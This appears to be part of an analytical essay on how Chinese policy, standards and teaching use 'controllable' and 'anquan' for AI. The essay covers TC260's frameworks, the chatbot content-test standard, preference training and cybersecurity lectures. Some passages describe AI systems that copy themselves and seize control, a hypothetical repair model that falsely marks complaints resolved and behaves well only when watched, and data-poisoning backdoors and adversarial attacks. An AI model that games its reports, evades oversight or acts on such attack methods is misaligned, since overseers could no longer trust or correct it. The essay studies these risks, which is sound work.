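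By April 2025, when the Politburo held another study session on AI, Xi was using different phrases for the two ideas. He wanted "independently controllable" (自主可控) hardware and software, and in a later passage called for monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI "safe, reliable and controllable". Zheng Nanning, the expert who briefed that session, warned in July of loss of control through AI that repeatedly improves itself, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* on the 2025 World AI Conference. That warning doesn't show what he told the Politburo three months earlier, but by then the leaders were hearing from at least one adviser who took loss of control seriously.

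### Under human control

Expert committees were giving kekong a more technical meaning while the leaders' formula stayed vague. In June 2019 a committee advising the Ministry of Science and Technology published eight principles for AI governance, the fifth of which was "safe and controllable" (安全可控). Under it, the committee asked for systems that were more transparent, explainable, reliable and controllable, that could withstand interference, and that people could eventually audit, supervise and trace.

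Here "controllable" plainly refers to the AI system, not its supply chain or the economy. But the committee uses the word to explain itself and does not say who should control the system. It raises its concern about more advanced future AI under a different principle, "agile governance", where it calls for continuing research into the risks. A teacher who used only the "safe and controllable" paragraph would miss that concern.

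The same committee was much clearer in its *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence* of September 2021. Under one of the six basic norms, "ensure controllability and trustworthiness" (确保可控可信), it wrote that people have the right to decide whether to accept an AI service, and to leave an interaction or suspend an AI system at any time. It also called for AI to always be under human control.

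This text directly connects kekong to human control and specifies a means, the power to stop the system. But it is vague about who "people" are. It lists the right to leave an interaction alongside the right to suspend the system, as if the same person held both, though a customer can close a bank's chatbot window and only the bank can suspend the chatbot. Sheehan also points out that the norms were soft law from a single ministry and did not necessarily represent the party leadership's views.

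Xi endorsed the idea in October 2023 in the *Global AI Governance Initiative*, a short statement of China's position on international rules for AI. The initiative repeats the call to keep AI always under human control, and makes developers responsible for this and for making AI more explainable and predictable. A separate passage calls for steady improvement in AI's "safety, reliability, controllability and fairness" (安全性、可靠性、可控性、公平性). The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology quotes this passage at the start of its 2024 report, *人工智能风险治理报告*.

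The *Initiative* also opposes countries that disrupt the global AI supply chain, and it opposes the use of AI to manipulate public opinion or spread disinformation abroad. It mentions each danger without showing which worried Xi most, and it doesn't call either of these a matter of controllability.

Diplomats found the *Initiative*'s part on human control useful. Two weeks later, Wu Zhaohui, a vice-minister of science and technology, cited the document at the British government's AI Safety Summit and called for AI to remain under human control, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #4*. Sheehan is cautious about reading much into China's attendance, because Chinese officials also feared being left out of international rule-making.

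In China, both meanings were in use in the summer of 2024. In July the party leadership called for a system to oversee AI anquan, in a passage on public safety that also covered food, drugs and disaster relief. An official explainer focused on AI's effects on society, giving as examples risks to employment, privacy and the norms of international relations, which the 2017 plan had also covered. Soon afterwards an article in the *People's Daily*, the party's main newspaper, called for research into "frontier safety technology" and for the "safety and controllability of general-purpose large models", in Sheehan's translation. This article seems to be about whether people can control the models.

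### Version 1.0 of the Framework

TC260 published the first version of its *AI Safety Governance Framework* in September 2024. The framework's four principles concern prudence, flexible regulation, the combination of technical and managerial measures, and international cooperation. TC260 did not mention human control in any of them.

The committee, TC260, did list dangers that correspond to all three kinds of control, in widely separated places. It put supply disruptions among the risks inherent in AI systems, and blamed "certain countries" for using export restrictions to cut off chips, software and tools. It put false or harmful output, which could threaten national and "ideological security", under "cyberspace risks". It put the risk of AI becoming uncontrollable last among the ethical risks, after discrimination and disturbance of the traditional social order, and described systems that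 acquire outside resources, copy themselves, become self-aware and try to seize control from humans.

The committee described this danger but offered little in response. TC260's text lists two technical measures against ethical risks. Developers should filter training data and check outputs to prevent discrimination, and AI in government, critical infrastructure and other sensitive areas should have efficient emergency controls. Such controls might help if a system in a power station misbehaved, but the recommendation would not cover a system that copied itself from an ordinary office.

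By comparison, TC260 told developers to consider the supply-chain security of chips, software, tools, computing infrastructure and data sources, and to track and repair flaws. It also used "loss of control" in an everyday sense, to describe AI in cars, hospitals and finance failing because of improper use or an outside attack. This kind of failure doesn't require the AI to have goals of its own.

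### Version 2.0

Version 2.0 followed on 15 September 2025. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, from a European project that monitors Chinese standards, describes the new version's main additions as a third category of risk ("derivative" harms to society and the environment) and a five-level risk scale from low to extremely serious. A new principle is more relevant to the meaning of kekong. Jiang (2025), in *Framework seeks to keep AI in line*, reports that it covers trustworthy applications and preventing loss of control, and that a new addendum requires ultimate human control and value alignment.

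The description of the danger hardly changed. Systems might still acquire resources, copy themselves, become self-aware and compete with humanity for control. TC260 added that this could follow a sudden and unexpected "leap" in intelligence. But preventing loss of control was now one of the document's principles of governance.

The countermeasures also became more specific. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) quotes a requirement for a human control system at critical stages, so that people keep the final decision. For extreme situations, TC260 suggested circuit breakers and "one-click control". Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* mentions ways to return a model to an earlier version during development.

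So version 2.0 answers all four questions. Humans control the AI system by keeping the final decision and the means to stop it, in case it threatens human survival. But a circuit breaker only works if somebody knows when to use it, and nobody would use one on the loan model, because it behaves well whenever anyone is checking. Value alignment, if developers could achieve it, would prevent that problem.

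Jiang reports that Hong Yanqing, a cybersecurity professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, said the new principle should keep the evolution of AI "safe, reliable and controllable", guard against runaway risks to human survival and keep AI firmly under human control. Xi used the same formula in 2018, but Hong applied it to a danger that the 2017 plan did not mention. Sheehan and Singer warn that commentaries like Hong's are an imperfect guide to how officials will apply a document. Still, a Chinese reader looking for an expert account of the Framework would find "controllable" explained as human control.

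Version 2.0 introduced a new confusion by using "loss of control" for a kind of misuse. In 2024 TC260 had listed help with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons as "misuse of dual-use items and technologies". In 2025 it wrote of "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities" of such weapons. The danger is that terrorists will get information from an AI system that does what they ask, so people lose control of the knowledge but not necessarily of the AI. A student who read every "loss of control" in the Framework as a warning about runaway AI would overcount those warnings.

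The official announcement was vaguer than the document. In Geopolitechs' translation, an official hoped that version 2.0 would foster a "safe, trustworthy, and controllable AI development ecosystem". An engineer can't switch off an ecosystem of companies, laboratories and users, so "controllable" here seems to refer again to the government's management of AI as a whole. Lin (2025) uses almost the same phrase in *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management*, an article for *Science and Technology Daily*, and later writes of avoiding "uncontrollable risks to human survival and development". She doesn't mention the change in meaning, and most readers probably wouldn't notice it.

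Sheehan and Singer suggest why the party might not feel much need to separate these meanings. They write that it fears AI could escape "human—and therefore the party's—control". If humans in general lose control of a system, the party has lost it too. But human control isn't enough for the party, because a dissident can have complete control of a well-behaved model on a laptop while the party has none.

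The Framework is guidance that companies do not have to follow. Sheehan and Singer judge that controlling politically sensitive content has been the main reason for China's binding AI rules so far, and they expect this to continue. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) cites other scholars who find the same emphasis on content across those rules. A major state-affiliated think tank also ranked loss of control lower than the new principle might suggest. Its report, described in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, acknowledged the risk of losing control of artificial general intelligence but gave it medium-to-low priority because it was unlikely to happen soon.

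### The formula since then

Officials continued to use the formula in its looser sense. In November 2025, two months after version 2.0, a vice-minister of justice, Li Mingzheng, said China would set legal "red lines" and ensure that AI developed in a safe, reliable and controllable manner. At the same forum, a deputy director of the Cyberspace Administration, Yang Jianwen, spoke about gaps in data security, biased algorithms and deepfakes. Neither official mentioned AI escaping human control, according to *Senior officials call for legal 'red lines' in AI development* (Jiang, 2025). As in 2017, the state was to control the development of AI through law.

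The Ministry of Education used its longer version of the phrase "safe and controllable" in the April 2026 plan but did not define "controllable". A school could buy a Chinese-made AI homework tutor with a strict content filter and reasonably believe it had complied, without asking whether teachers could tell what the tutor rewarded pupils for.

The people who write China's AI guidance have repeatedly raised loss of control. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* newsletter reported on 10 September 2026 that the country's AI regulator had flagged loss of control as a risk, and on 23 September it covered version 3.0 of TC260's Framework. A lecturer who puts "safe and controllable AI" on a syllabus can now find official support for a class on domestic chips, lawful output or systems that resist correction.

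## Anquan as security of the state and control of content

China's Ministry of Education wants every undergraduate to take a course on national security (国家安全), including those who never take one on AI. In the doctrine behind that course, anquan covers much more than "national security" does in English, and the security of the political system is the foundation for all the other kinds. Chinese regulators rank their concerns similarly when they test what a chatbot writes. The doctrine can also cover AI that escapes human control, and a few Chinese scholars have applied it that way.

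### One doctrine, many kinds of anquan

Xi Jinping introduced the doctrine in 2014 as 总体国家安全观, usually translated as the "holistic" view of national security. In its 2020 guidelines on teaching the subject, the Ministry of Education gives students a formula to learn, in which the security of the people is the aim, political security is the root and economic security is the basis. Military, technological, cultural and social security are safeguards, and promoting international security is a support.

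The ministry then lists twelve fields, from political security to the security of China's interests overseas, and adds newer ones such as space, the deep sea, the polar regions and biology. Students learn that a separatist movement, a financial crisis, a telephone scam and an invasive plant are all state security problems.

Neither "safety" nor "security" fits all of these fields. Under nuclear anquan (核安全), for instance, the ministry wants students to know about leaks from power stations and badly handled waste, as well as nuclear terrorism. It doesn't sort dangers by whether anyone intends them. In each field, the state has something at stake and a duty to act, and almost any harm from AI would meet both conditions if it were large enough.

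Political security covers the security of the regime, the political system and ideology. Students should learn that the regime's security depends on the party's leadership, and that ideological security depends on keeping Marxism in its guiding position. The threats include infiltration and subversion by hostile forces, but also corruption inside the party and weakening political belief among the public.

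The formula seems to leave open whether the people or the party come first. The ministry says the two cannot conflict, because political security is the basic guarantee of the people's security. A student who accepts this has no reason to ask whether a measure that protects the party also protects the public, but one who thinks governments sometimes harm their own citizens will want to ask, including about AI.

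### How the doctrine reaches students

In *教育部关于加强大中小学国家安全教育的实施意见* (2018), the Ministry of Education said that national security education should cover every stage of schooling and enter "schools, textbooks and heads". Two years later it said that pupils should get at least 32 class hours over each of the primary, junior secondary and senior secondary stages, and that universities should run a foundation course worth at least one credit. Xinhua's *China releases guidelines on national security education* (2020) said that students would learn about the national interests in various areas, the threats to them and how to safeguard them.

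Beyond the course, the ministry tells lecturers in other subjects to work national security into their teaching without forcing connections, and tells institutions to record students' performance in their personal files. A machine learning lecturer therefore has an official reason to discuss state security even if none of the students has chosen the subject.

It is harder to establish what students are taught about AI. The main text of the 2020 guidelines does not mention it, but a long appendix of teaching points for each field includes it under military security, as something rival armed forces compete over. University students are to learn that the struggle in new domains such as space, networks and AI is becoming sharper and more complex.

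A lecturer could use other items to discuss AI's own dangers. Under technological security, university students are to learn about guarding against the "double-edged sword" effect of technology, and about research ethics. This field also mentions loss of control (失控), but it means losing control of "scientific data and technological resources". The ministry suggests teaching this in information technology classes from senior secondary school. The threats it puts first in this field are weak basic research and core technologies that others control.

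The national textbook, the *National Security Education Reader for University Students* (国家安全教育大学生读本), would be better evidence, but its text is not easy to find online, so it is unclear what it tells students about AI. Guangdong's education department describes it as part of the ministry's series of Marxist textbooks, and wants teachers to build case studies around it that convey the idea of "big anquan" (大安全).

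AI may since have gained its own teaching guideline. According to Academic Jobs' *China Releases 20 Specialized Teaching Guidelines for University National Security Education*, the ministry has issued separate guidelines for 20 fields, including AI security. Academic Jobs is a careers website, and the article's list of fields omits network security, though it says the network security guideline was the first to appear. If the report is right, lecturers on the compulsory course now have official guidance on AI anquan as a branch of state security. The guideline's title alone would not show whether it covers foreign chips, deepfakes or systems that resist correction.

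The slogan of the 2025 student case contest on AI and national security presents AI as a protector of national security, not as a threat to it. It translates roughly as "AI escorts national security, innovation leads a secure future". The University of International Relations (国际关系学院) led the contest's organisers, and the office of the Beijing party committee's national security commission was among the supervising bodies.

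### What a chatbot may not write

Content security (内容安全) is the part of state security that Chinese AI developers deal with most often. Before releasing a chatbot to the public, a company must file (备案) it with the Cyberspace Administration, which requires meeting the regulator's standards. China Media Project describes the main requirements of a national standard for generative AI that took effect on 1 November 2025. Developers must filter their training data and follow set methods for labelling it. They must also write a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, in every language and type of content the service supports, and update it at least once a month.

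The questions have to cover 31 risks in five groups. The first is violations of "core socialist values", including subversion, separatism, harm to national security, terrorism, violence and pornography. The others are discrimination, commercial wrongdoing such as the theft of trade secrets, violations of people's rights such as privacy and reputation, and answers too inaccurate or unreliable for services where mistakes are harmful, such as medical advice.

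TC260 had already set pass marks in a technical document of February 2024, which it then adapted into the national standard.

| What developers test | Smallest sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items | 96% acceptable |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of the data | 98% acceptable |
| Answers to questions from the test bank | 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable |
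| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | Refuses at most 5% |

The last row prevents developers from passing with a chatbot that refuses everything. The questions the chatbot should answer include some about China's political system, history, and heroes and martyrs. So developers have to teach a model what it may say about these subjects as well as when to refuse.

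These tests assess the text a model produces. A model could give an unacceptable answer to 100 of the 1,000 questions and still pass. That failure rate may be tolerable for insults but would be alarming for a system that could act on its answers. None of the 31 risks concerns a model that deceives its operators, copies itself or resists shutdown.

*Chinese AISI Counterparts*, a survey of Chinese institutions that do work similar to that of the British and American AI safety institutes, reports that an initial draft of TC260's technical document mentioned "long-term risks", including deception by AI and the production of biological weapons. The first draft of the national standard did not mention them.

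This is easy to overstate, since a checklist for public chatbots may be a poor place for risks that nobody yet knows how to test with 2,000 questions, and TC260 described loss of control in its *AI Safety Governance Framework* a few months after that draft. But the Framework is voluntary, while a company has to satisfy the regulator about content before it can launch a public chatbot, so an engineer with only a week left before filing will work on the test bank.

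### The same training, two refusals

Developers can use the same method to teach a model to refuse political criticism and to refuse advice on weapons. Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, published an account of its practices with a state standards institute in April 2025. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #20* reports that Alibaba trains its models with direct preference optimisation (DPO), among other techniques, on data fitted to Chinese regulations and culture.

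In DPO, developers give a model pairs of answers to the same question, with one answer in each pair marked as preferred. Training makes the preferred answer more probable and the other less so. Suppose a user asks how to make a nerve agent at home, and the model can only refuse or give the recipe. Before training it refuses 20 per cent of the time. Afterwards it refuses 98 per cent of the time. The method scores the change with a margin, *M*:

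*M* = β × [ln(0.98 ÷ 0.20) − ln(0.02 ÷ 0.80)]

The first logarithm is about 1.59 and the second about −3.69. The developers choose β, which controls how far the model may drift from its earlier behaviour. If they set it to 0.5, *M* is about 2.64. The training error is −ln[1 ÷ (1 + e^−*M*)], which falls from 0.69 before training, when *M* is zero, to 0.07.

Suppose another user asks for help with an essay criticising the party's control of the press. The raters again mark the refusal as the better answer, and the model again starts at 20 per cent and ends at 98. The numbers are the same because the formula includes only probabilities, not the raters' reasons for preferring an answer. It would work equally well to make the model refuse harmless requests, such as those for recipes.

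The two refusals protect different groups. If the model won't explain nerve agents, a would-be poisoner has to look elsewhere, which protects people from misuse. Its refusal to criticise press control protects the party. But neither refusal reveals much about the model's goals, meaning what it would try to bring about if someone gave it a task and left it to work unsupervised.

Two models that both refuse 98 per cent of forbidden political questions could still behave very differently when given a task. If a university put each in charge of repairs in one of its dormitories and told it to reduce the number of open complaints, one might send plumbers while the other marked complaints as resolved with the ceiling still leaking. Questions about separatism would not reveal this difference, and the second model might write the more correct essay on core socialist values.

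China Media Project's own tests show that the refusals have little to do with a general disposition. It asked three Chinese models, in English, to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. Zhipu's GLM-4.5 and DeepSeek's R1 named none and praised the government's work for ethnic minorities. Alibaba's Qwen3 named some but also praised that work. The DeepSeek answer came through an outside company that hosts the model, which suggests that DeepSeek had trained the model itself to answer this way instead of relying only on a filter in its own app. However, three answers to one question can show only what the models have learned to write about Uyghurs.

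Content rules have, however, given Chinese companies a lot of practice in controlling models, and a developer who couldn't keep a model off forbidden subjects would be unlikely to get it to stop when told. Alibaba has built its own tools for attacking its models before release, and Concordia AI observes that many of its methods are the same as those of Western companies. It also finds that Alibaba's work is mostly about complying with Chinese rules, and that the account of this work does not discuss catastrophic risks. The practice helps with behaviour that raters can see and judge, but much less when a model behaves well because it is being observed.

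Some Chinese testers have tried to address this problem by testing content. The Fangsheng tests, run by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, check a model's output for gender bias, violence and offences against "public order and morality". They also check for "anti-human inclinations" and "appeals for rights". *Chinese AISI Counterparts* suggests that these last two checks may reflect concern about loss of control, since an academy report on the tests cited Geoffrey Hinton's fear that AI might take over. Presumably the testers want to catch a model that writes about overthrowing humanity or demands rights for itself. Such a model would deserve a closer look, but the repair model would never write these things because it only closes complaints.

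According to Concordia AI, a group at Beijing Foreign Studies University searched language models for the artificial neurons most active when a model expresses particular core socialist values, such as patriotism or the rule of law. The group then switched those neurons off to see whether the model's support for the value changed. Someone looking for a hidden goal might use similar tools. But the group measured support for approved values, which might not distinguish the two dormitory models, since both could endorse all the same things.

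### Does official AI safety put the regime first?

Some critics conclude that the Chinese state defines AI safety differently from how it is defined elsewhere. Bethany Allen, Nathan Attrill and Fergus Ryan of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank in Canberra, write in Open Forum's *'AI safety' also means protection from authoritarian abuse* that the Chinese government's definition "prioritises regime security above human wellbeing". They cite the institute's research, which found that AI now carries out much of the state's online censorship, and that the government supports language models for Uyghur and Tibetan to monitor what people say in those languages. Police, courts and prisons also use AI, including systems that watch inmates' facial expressions.

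This is a serious charge about what the state does with AI, but it is weaker evidence about a definition, which the article does not quote. A government could use AI to oppress people and also worry about losing control of it.

Alex Colville of China Media Project objects to a growing belief in the West that China shares its concerns about AI. He gives the example of Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who wrote that China cares about "the same safety risks as us". Colville replies that violations of core socialist values top the content standard's list of risks. One of the bodies involved in drafting the standard also helped write a set of sample questions, which treat human rights advocacy as a possible threat to state power, and academic research and public art as possible forms of terrorism and extremism.

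Ten of the 17 companies that had signed the December 2024 pledge on AI safety contributed to the standard. Colville infers from this that the standard is probably a fair guide to what these companies meant by "AI safety and security" in the pledge. He also notes that some people who study catastrophic risk count AI that helps authoritarian governments shape public opinion as one of the catastrophes, so in their view success at content security would be a safety failure.

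His evidence about content is good. The list is ordered as one would expect from a doctrine based on political security, and companies that need a licence to operate will take the list seriously. But he is reading a standard for what chatbots write, and in any country such a standard would mostly concern forbidden writing. The companies' pledge dealt with testing more generally, and a company can comply with a censor while meaning something else by "safety" in another document.

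Sheehan, one of the people Colville disagrees with, relies on a different text. In July 2024 the party's leaders held the Third Plenum, a meeting that sets economic and social policy for about five years. In their decision, they called on the country to "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence", in the official English translation. They did not specify which dangers they meant, so Sheehan looks at the surrounding text.

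The decision's call about AI comes in a passage on public safety, within a long section on national security. The passage also covers food, drugs, disaster relief and the monitoring of biological risks, and a call to strengthen cybersecurity comes immediately before the one about AI. Sheehan concludes that the call about AI refers to large threats to the public, comparable to industrial accidents or epidemics. He is confident that it does not refer to the content AI generates, because a separate part of the decision deals with that.

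The translators' choices fit his reading. The Chinese text uses anquan for all of these, while the official English translation uses "biosafety and biosecurity" for biology, "cybersecurity" for networks and "safety" for AI. Someone working for the party grouped AI with food and medicine. Most of the dangers listed near AI can also arise without an enemy. Drugs with unforeseen side effects and AI systems with the wrong goals harm people even if their makers meant well.

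Neighbouring sentences are limited evidence of what the leaders meant, since they could have grouped AI with drugs because both need inspectors, without any view about how AI might fail. The party's later commentaries did not settle the question, and Sheehan calls the picture mixed. He also agrees with the critics that the older rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes required companies to carry out "safety/security evaluations" mainly to keep politically sensitive or otherwise harmful content from spreading.

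The disagreement is partly about which document deserves more weight. The content standard sets pass marks that companies change their models to meet. The plenum's sentence had no such force in 2024, but it came from the top of the party and gave officials permission to regulate AI for reasons unrelated to censorship. Together, the two texts are evidence against the claim that official AI anquan is *only* about protecting the regime, but they do little to weaken the critics' other claim, that the regime comes first when interests conflict.

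### Extreme risk as a matter of state security

State security is broad enough to cover invasive plants, so it can also cover the risk of human extinction. Lu Chuanying (鲁传颖), an international relations scholar at Tongji University in Shanghai, argued in February 2025 that the government should put existential risks from AI on the national security agenda. His essay appeared in *People's Tribune*, a journal run by the party's main newspaper. According to Concordia AI, he divided the risks into defects in the technology, misuse and careless deployment, and society's failure to respond. One of his examples was the use of uninterpretable AI systems in the command and control of nuclear weapons.

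Lu also suggested that China create a body to coordinate safety work between government, industry and researchers, with the American AI Safety Institute as a possible model. Two months later, in a talk at Alibaba, he ranked existential risk from AI as more critical than national and military security. In that talk he used "national security" more narrowly than the doctrine does. In the essay, he had used the doctrine's broader sense to place extreme risk within the official doctrine.

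Calling a problem a matter of state security is a sensible way for a Chinese scholar to get a hearing, because it gives the party a reason to act that it already accepts and avoids the suspicion that the concern is imported from abroad. But it also puts the problem in the same category as espionage and subversion, and officials used to dealing with those may look for an enemy behind it.

The minister of state security, Chen Yixin, wrote about AI in a party journal the same spring. He described its growth as "explosive", accused advanced countries of trying to block others from catching up, and wanted better risk assessment so that new technologies would be "safe, reliable and controllable". Concordia AI reads that phrase as a hint of concern about loss of control. That may be right, but the phrase has had so many meanings that it is weak evidence, and Chen's complaint about foreign countries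 is far more explicit.

In *从二阶防控到四阶规避* (2025), roughly "From Second-Order Prevention to Fourth-Order Avoidance", Weng Chunlu (翁春露) warns of a "Chernobyl accident" in AI. He was then a doctoral student at the Central Party School in Beijing, specialising in national security policy and law. Weng argues that modernisation produces dangers that can undo it, as nuclear power did in 1986, and that AI is likely to do the same. In his account, some AI disasters would come as a complete surprise, while others would build up visibly as people found reasons to ignore them.

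He traces both kinds to the technology itself, and both can arise without an attacker. People and AI systems reach conclusions in such different ways that a doctor may be unable to follow an AI system's diagnosis, and the system may be unable to explain it. AI can also act too fast for anyone to intervene, so that a small error at the start becomes a large one by the end.

Weng thinks ordinary risk management, which he calls the "second-order" approach, covers too little. It consists of monitoring a danger as it develops and trying to limit the result. He wants regulators to first examine the AI system that creates the risk, and afterwards to also deal with the effects that later generations will inherit, in which he includes energy use and the loss of human skills.

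Weng's argument centres on the worst case, which he defines as AI breaking through human control and causing values, science and social order to collapse together. He wants designers to treat this as certain to happen, not as a small probability. Taken literally, that is hard to defend, and he does not estimate its likelihood. It makes more sense as a rule for engineers, who may design a dam to withstand a flood they never expect to see.

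Several of his proposals cover what the content standards leave out. He wants monitors to scan an AI system's underlying decision-making and "not merely its surface output". Critical systems would have a physical cut-off that works independently of their software. Models that can write code by themselves would undergo a monthly audit of their reasoning. A country that detected an extreme risk could have parts of similar systems frozen worldwide. He also suggests that a group of people live entirely apart from AI so that it could never learn how they think, an idea he takes from Liu Cixin's science fiction novels.

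Nobody yet knows how to do some of this reliably, least of all how to read a large model's reasoning from its internal workings. But the paper is plainly about loss of control, its title contains anquan, and it comes from the school that trains the party's officials. Its connection with state security lies mostly in who wrote it. Weng's field is national security law, and a national research grant on that subject paid for the work, but the paper discusses humanity and future generations far more than the state.

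Weng's survey of earlier research discusses the two concerns together. Under the heading "technology out of control" (技术失控), he cites Nick Bostrom on machines that improve themselves beyond human control, and then a 2016 paper on a cleaning robot that pursues its training goal in ways its designers did not want. In the same paragraph, without explaining the change of subject, he next cites a warning that ChatGPT and other foreign AI could bring ideological infiltration and violate China's digital sovereignty.

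Gao Wen, who directs Peng Cheng Lab, is another example. He has led a Politburo study session on AI, and *Chinese AISI Counterparts* advises foreign safety institutes against working with his laboratory because of its close links with the Chinese military. In 2021 he co-wrote a paper on artificial general intelligence, in which he and his co-authors expected a catastrophe unless people took sufficient countermeasures. The paper's English title uses the term "security risks", although the danger that worried them was a machine that improves itself until people cannot control it.

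### When politics is what needs protecting

*人工智能影响政治安全的逻辑及其风险治理* (2022), by Zhang Yanhua (张彦华) and Xu Fan (徐帆), examines how AI affects political security, a very different sense of anquan. Both work at a centre for the governance of online risks at the China University of Mining and Technology. The three dangers they identify are conflict over sovereignty in cyberspace, a public that drifts away from mainstream ideology, and weaker support for the political system.

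Zhang and Xu worry most about recommendation algorithms. An app learns what a user likes and supplies more of it, so users settle into separate bubbles that official ideas do not easily reach. Because people like gossip and scandal, the apps favor these over serious political material. Zhang and Xu describe this as a failure of gatekeeping, since editors used to decide what the public saw. Foreign groups can exploit the same systems with automated accounts and deepfakes.

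Much of this resembles Western arguments about social media. But Zhang and Xu complain that users no longer hear the mainstream view, whereas an American critic of filter bubbles might complain that voters no longer hear opposing views.

Zhang and Xu also notice faults in AI that involve no enemy. One is overfitting, in which a model learns its training data so closely that it does badly on anything new. They explain the concept correctly and point out that it could spoil a government decision based on AI. Overfitting matters to their argument because the policy would then fail, disorder and political rumours would spread, and political security would suffer.

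The same thing happens to a paper that Zhang and Xu cite by Seth Baum, an American researcher on global catastrophes, about how to encourage the development of safe and beneficial AI. They use it to support the observation that government policy lags behind the technology, but they don't explain what Baum wanted AI to be safe from.

Their remedies include audits of algorithms, clearer responsibility for companies and better public understanding of AI, and they want people to keep thinking for themselves rather than depend on AI. These measures would help against many kinds of harm. But a class that read only their article for a week on AI anquan could discuss machines, risk and control without considering whether an AI system might pursue a goal of its own. Weng's article would give the same class the opposite impression of what anquan means.

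### Failing to develop

The doctrine also gives students a reason to want more AI sooner. Under it, they are supposed to attend to both development and security, and Sheehan reports that Chinese scholars and policy advisers often quote a party saying, "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security" (不发展是最大的不安全). The last three characters, 不安全, mean "un-anquan".

The saying has some logic. A country without advanced AI might be unable to defend its networks against a country that had it, and a poor country has less to spend on safety of any kind. The saying also agrees with the ministry's teaching that dependence on others for core technology is a leading threat to technological security. Sheehan judges that China's leaders worry at least as much about falling further behind the United States as about the dangers of AI itself.

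But the saying makes it hard to use the word anquan to argue for caution. Suppose a student says in her national security class that China should delay a powerful model until its developers can tell whether it behaves the same way when nobody is watching. Her argument is about AI safety, but her lecturer can answer that delay is the greater danger, and the word anquan covers both arguments.

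## Anquan as protection of AI systems against attack

In cybersecurity teaching, anquan is an engineering problem. Students learn how an attacker could fool, corrupt or steal an AI system, and how to prevent it. Ji Xiaoyu's lecture *人工智能安全* at Zhejiang University is a good example. His slides for 2024, 2025 and 2026 are all online, so readers can see what he changed.

### One lecture in three versions

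The lecture is the second topic in a course on the security of the Internet of Things. In his 2024 slides, Ji opens by calling AI a double-edged sword for anquan. AI helps Google catch 99.9 per cent of spam, but it also helped fraudsters take 4.3 million yuan from a company head in Fuzhou within ten minutes. Ji explains how a model learns to classify pictures and how attackers exploit this through data poisoning, adversarial examples and "reverse engineering", which includes model theft. He then covers large language models, which face versions of the same attacks as well as prompt injection, and ends with defences. Ji sorts the main attacks by whether they damage confidentiality, integrity or availability, the same properties that Lin and colleagues use to define security.

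The 2025 version is almost identical, except that Ji renamed one attack and added a link to a video about self-driving cars. The 2026 version is twelve slides longer, and all the additions concern robots, cameras and other sensors. In one experiment, a robot that should pick up a carrot picks up a knife instead because the researchers have placed a specially designed patch, 57 centimetres by 43, in its view.

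Ji introduces the new material by claiming that the meaning and scope of anquan changed fundamentally as the field moved from older AI to large models and then to robots. On his slide, the change is mostly that attackers can now reach more, including a robot's sensors, moving parts and power supply. He also lists "bias and unfairness attacks" among the dangers of large models, but bias can arise without an attacker. For example, a hiring model can learn to prefer men from accurate records of a company's past decisions.

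Ji's laboratory uses the word "security" in English. The 2026 schedule for another course, USSLAB's *Wireless Networks Security and Privacy*, lists "AI security" as the fourth lecture.

In 2020, another laboratory taught much the same scheme in *人工智能系统安全综述*, a seminar talk by Wang Chen (王琛) on the anquan of AI systems. Wang started from confidentiality, integrity and availability, and sorted attacks by what the attacker knows and whether the attack happens during training or use. Wang named six risks, including social and state anquan, before turning to methods of attack. One example came from Ji's research, in which attackers gave voice assistants commands at frequencies too high for people to hear.

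### How the attacks work

An attacker poisons a model by tampering with its training data. Ji's simplest case uses handwritten digits. The attacker adds a small dot to some pictures of a 6, labels them as 1 and puts them in the training data. The model still learns to recognize ordinary sixes, so it passes its tests, but it classifies any 6 with a dot as a 1. The dot is the trigger for a "backdoor", which the attacker can use at any time. On a road, the trigger might be a yellow sticker that makes a car mistake a stop sign for a speed limit sign.

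Sometimes an attacker doesn't need access to the training data. Suppose a spam filter retrains itself on each day's mail. The attacker sends ordinary business emails from a blacklisted address, and the filter labels them as spam because of where they came from. It then learns that ordinary business language is a sign of spam and starts to block emails from real customers.

An attacker creates an adversarial example by altering a model's input without changing the model. In a simplified case, a car's camera takes pictures of only four pixels, each with a brightness between 0 and 1. The model multiplies each brightness by a weight, adds the results and classifies a road sign as "stop" if the total is above zero.

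| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 2 | −3 | 1 | −2 | |
| Original picture | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Attacker's picture | 0.54 | 0.36 | 0.44 | 0.26 | −0.08 |
| Original, slightly darker | 0.54 | 0.24 | 0.44 | 0.14 | 0.52 |

The original picture scores 0.40, so the car stops. An attacker who knows the weights darkens the pixels with positive weights by 0.06 and brightens those with negative weights by the same amount. Together these changes lower the total by 0.06 × (2 + 3 + 1 + 2) = 0.48, so the car drives on. If a passing cloud darkens every pixel by 0.06 instead, the effects partly cancel and the total rises to 0.52. Of the sixteen ways to move the four pixels up or down by 0.06, only the attacker's changes the model's decision.

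Real models are much more complicated than this, but the same idea works on them. Ji teaches the fast gradient sign method, which comes from a paper by Ian Goodfellow and colleagues:

*x′* = *x* + *ε* × sign(∇*ₓJ*)

Here *x* is the original picture, *x′* is the altered one, *J* is the model's error and *ε* is the size of the change to each pixel (0.06 in the example). The gradient ∇*ₓJ* shows whether brightening each pixel would raise or lower the error, and the sign function keeps only the direction. Because a photograph has so many pixels, *ε* can be too small for a person to notice.

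Attackers can also fool image-recognition software without altering the picture file. Ji and his colleagues aimed sound waves at a camera's image stabiliser, which then corrected for movement that wasn't happening. This blurred the picture, and the software mistook a car for a pedestrian.

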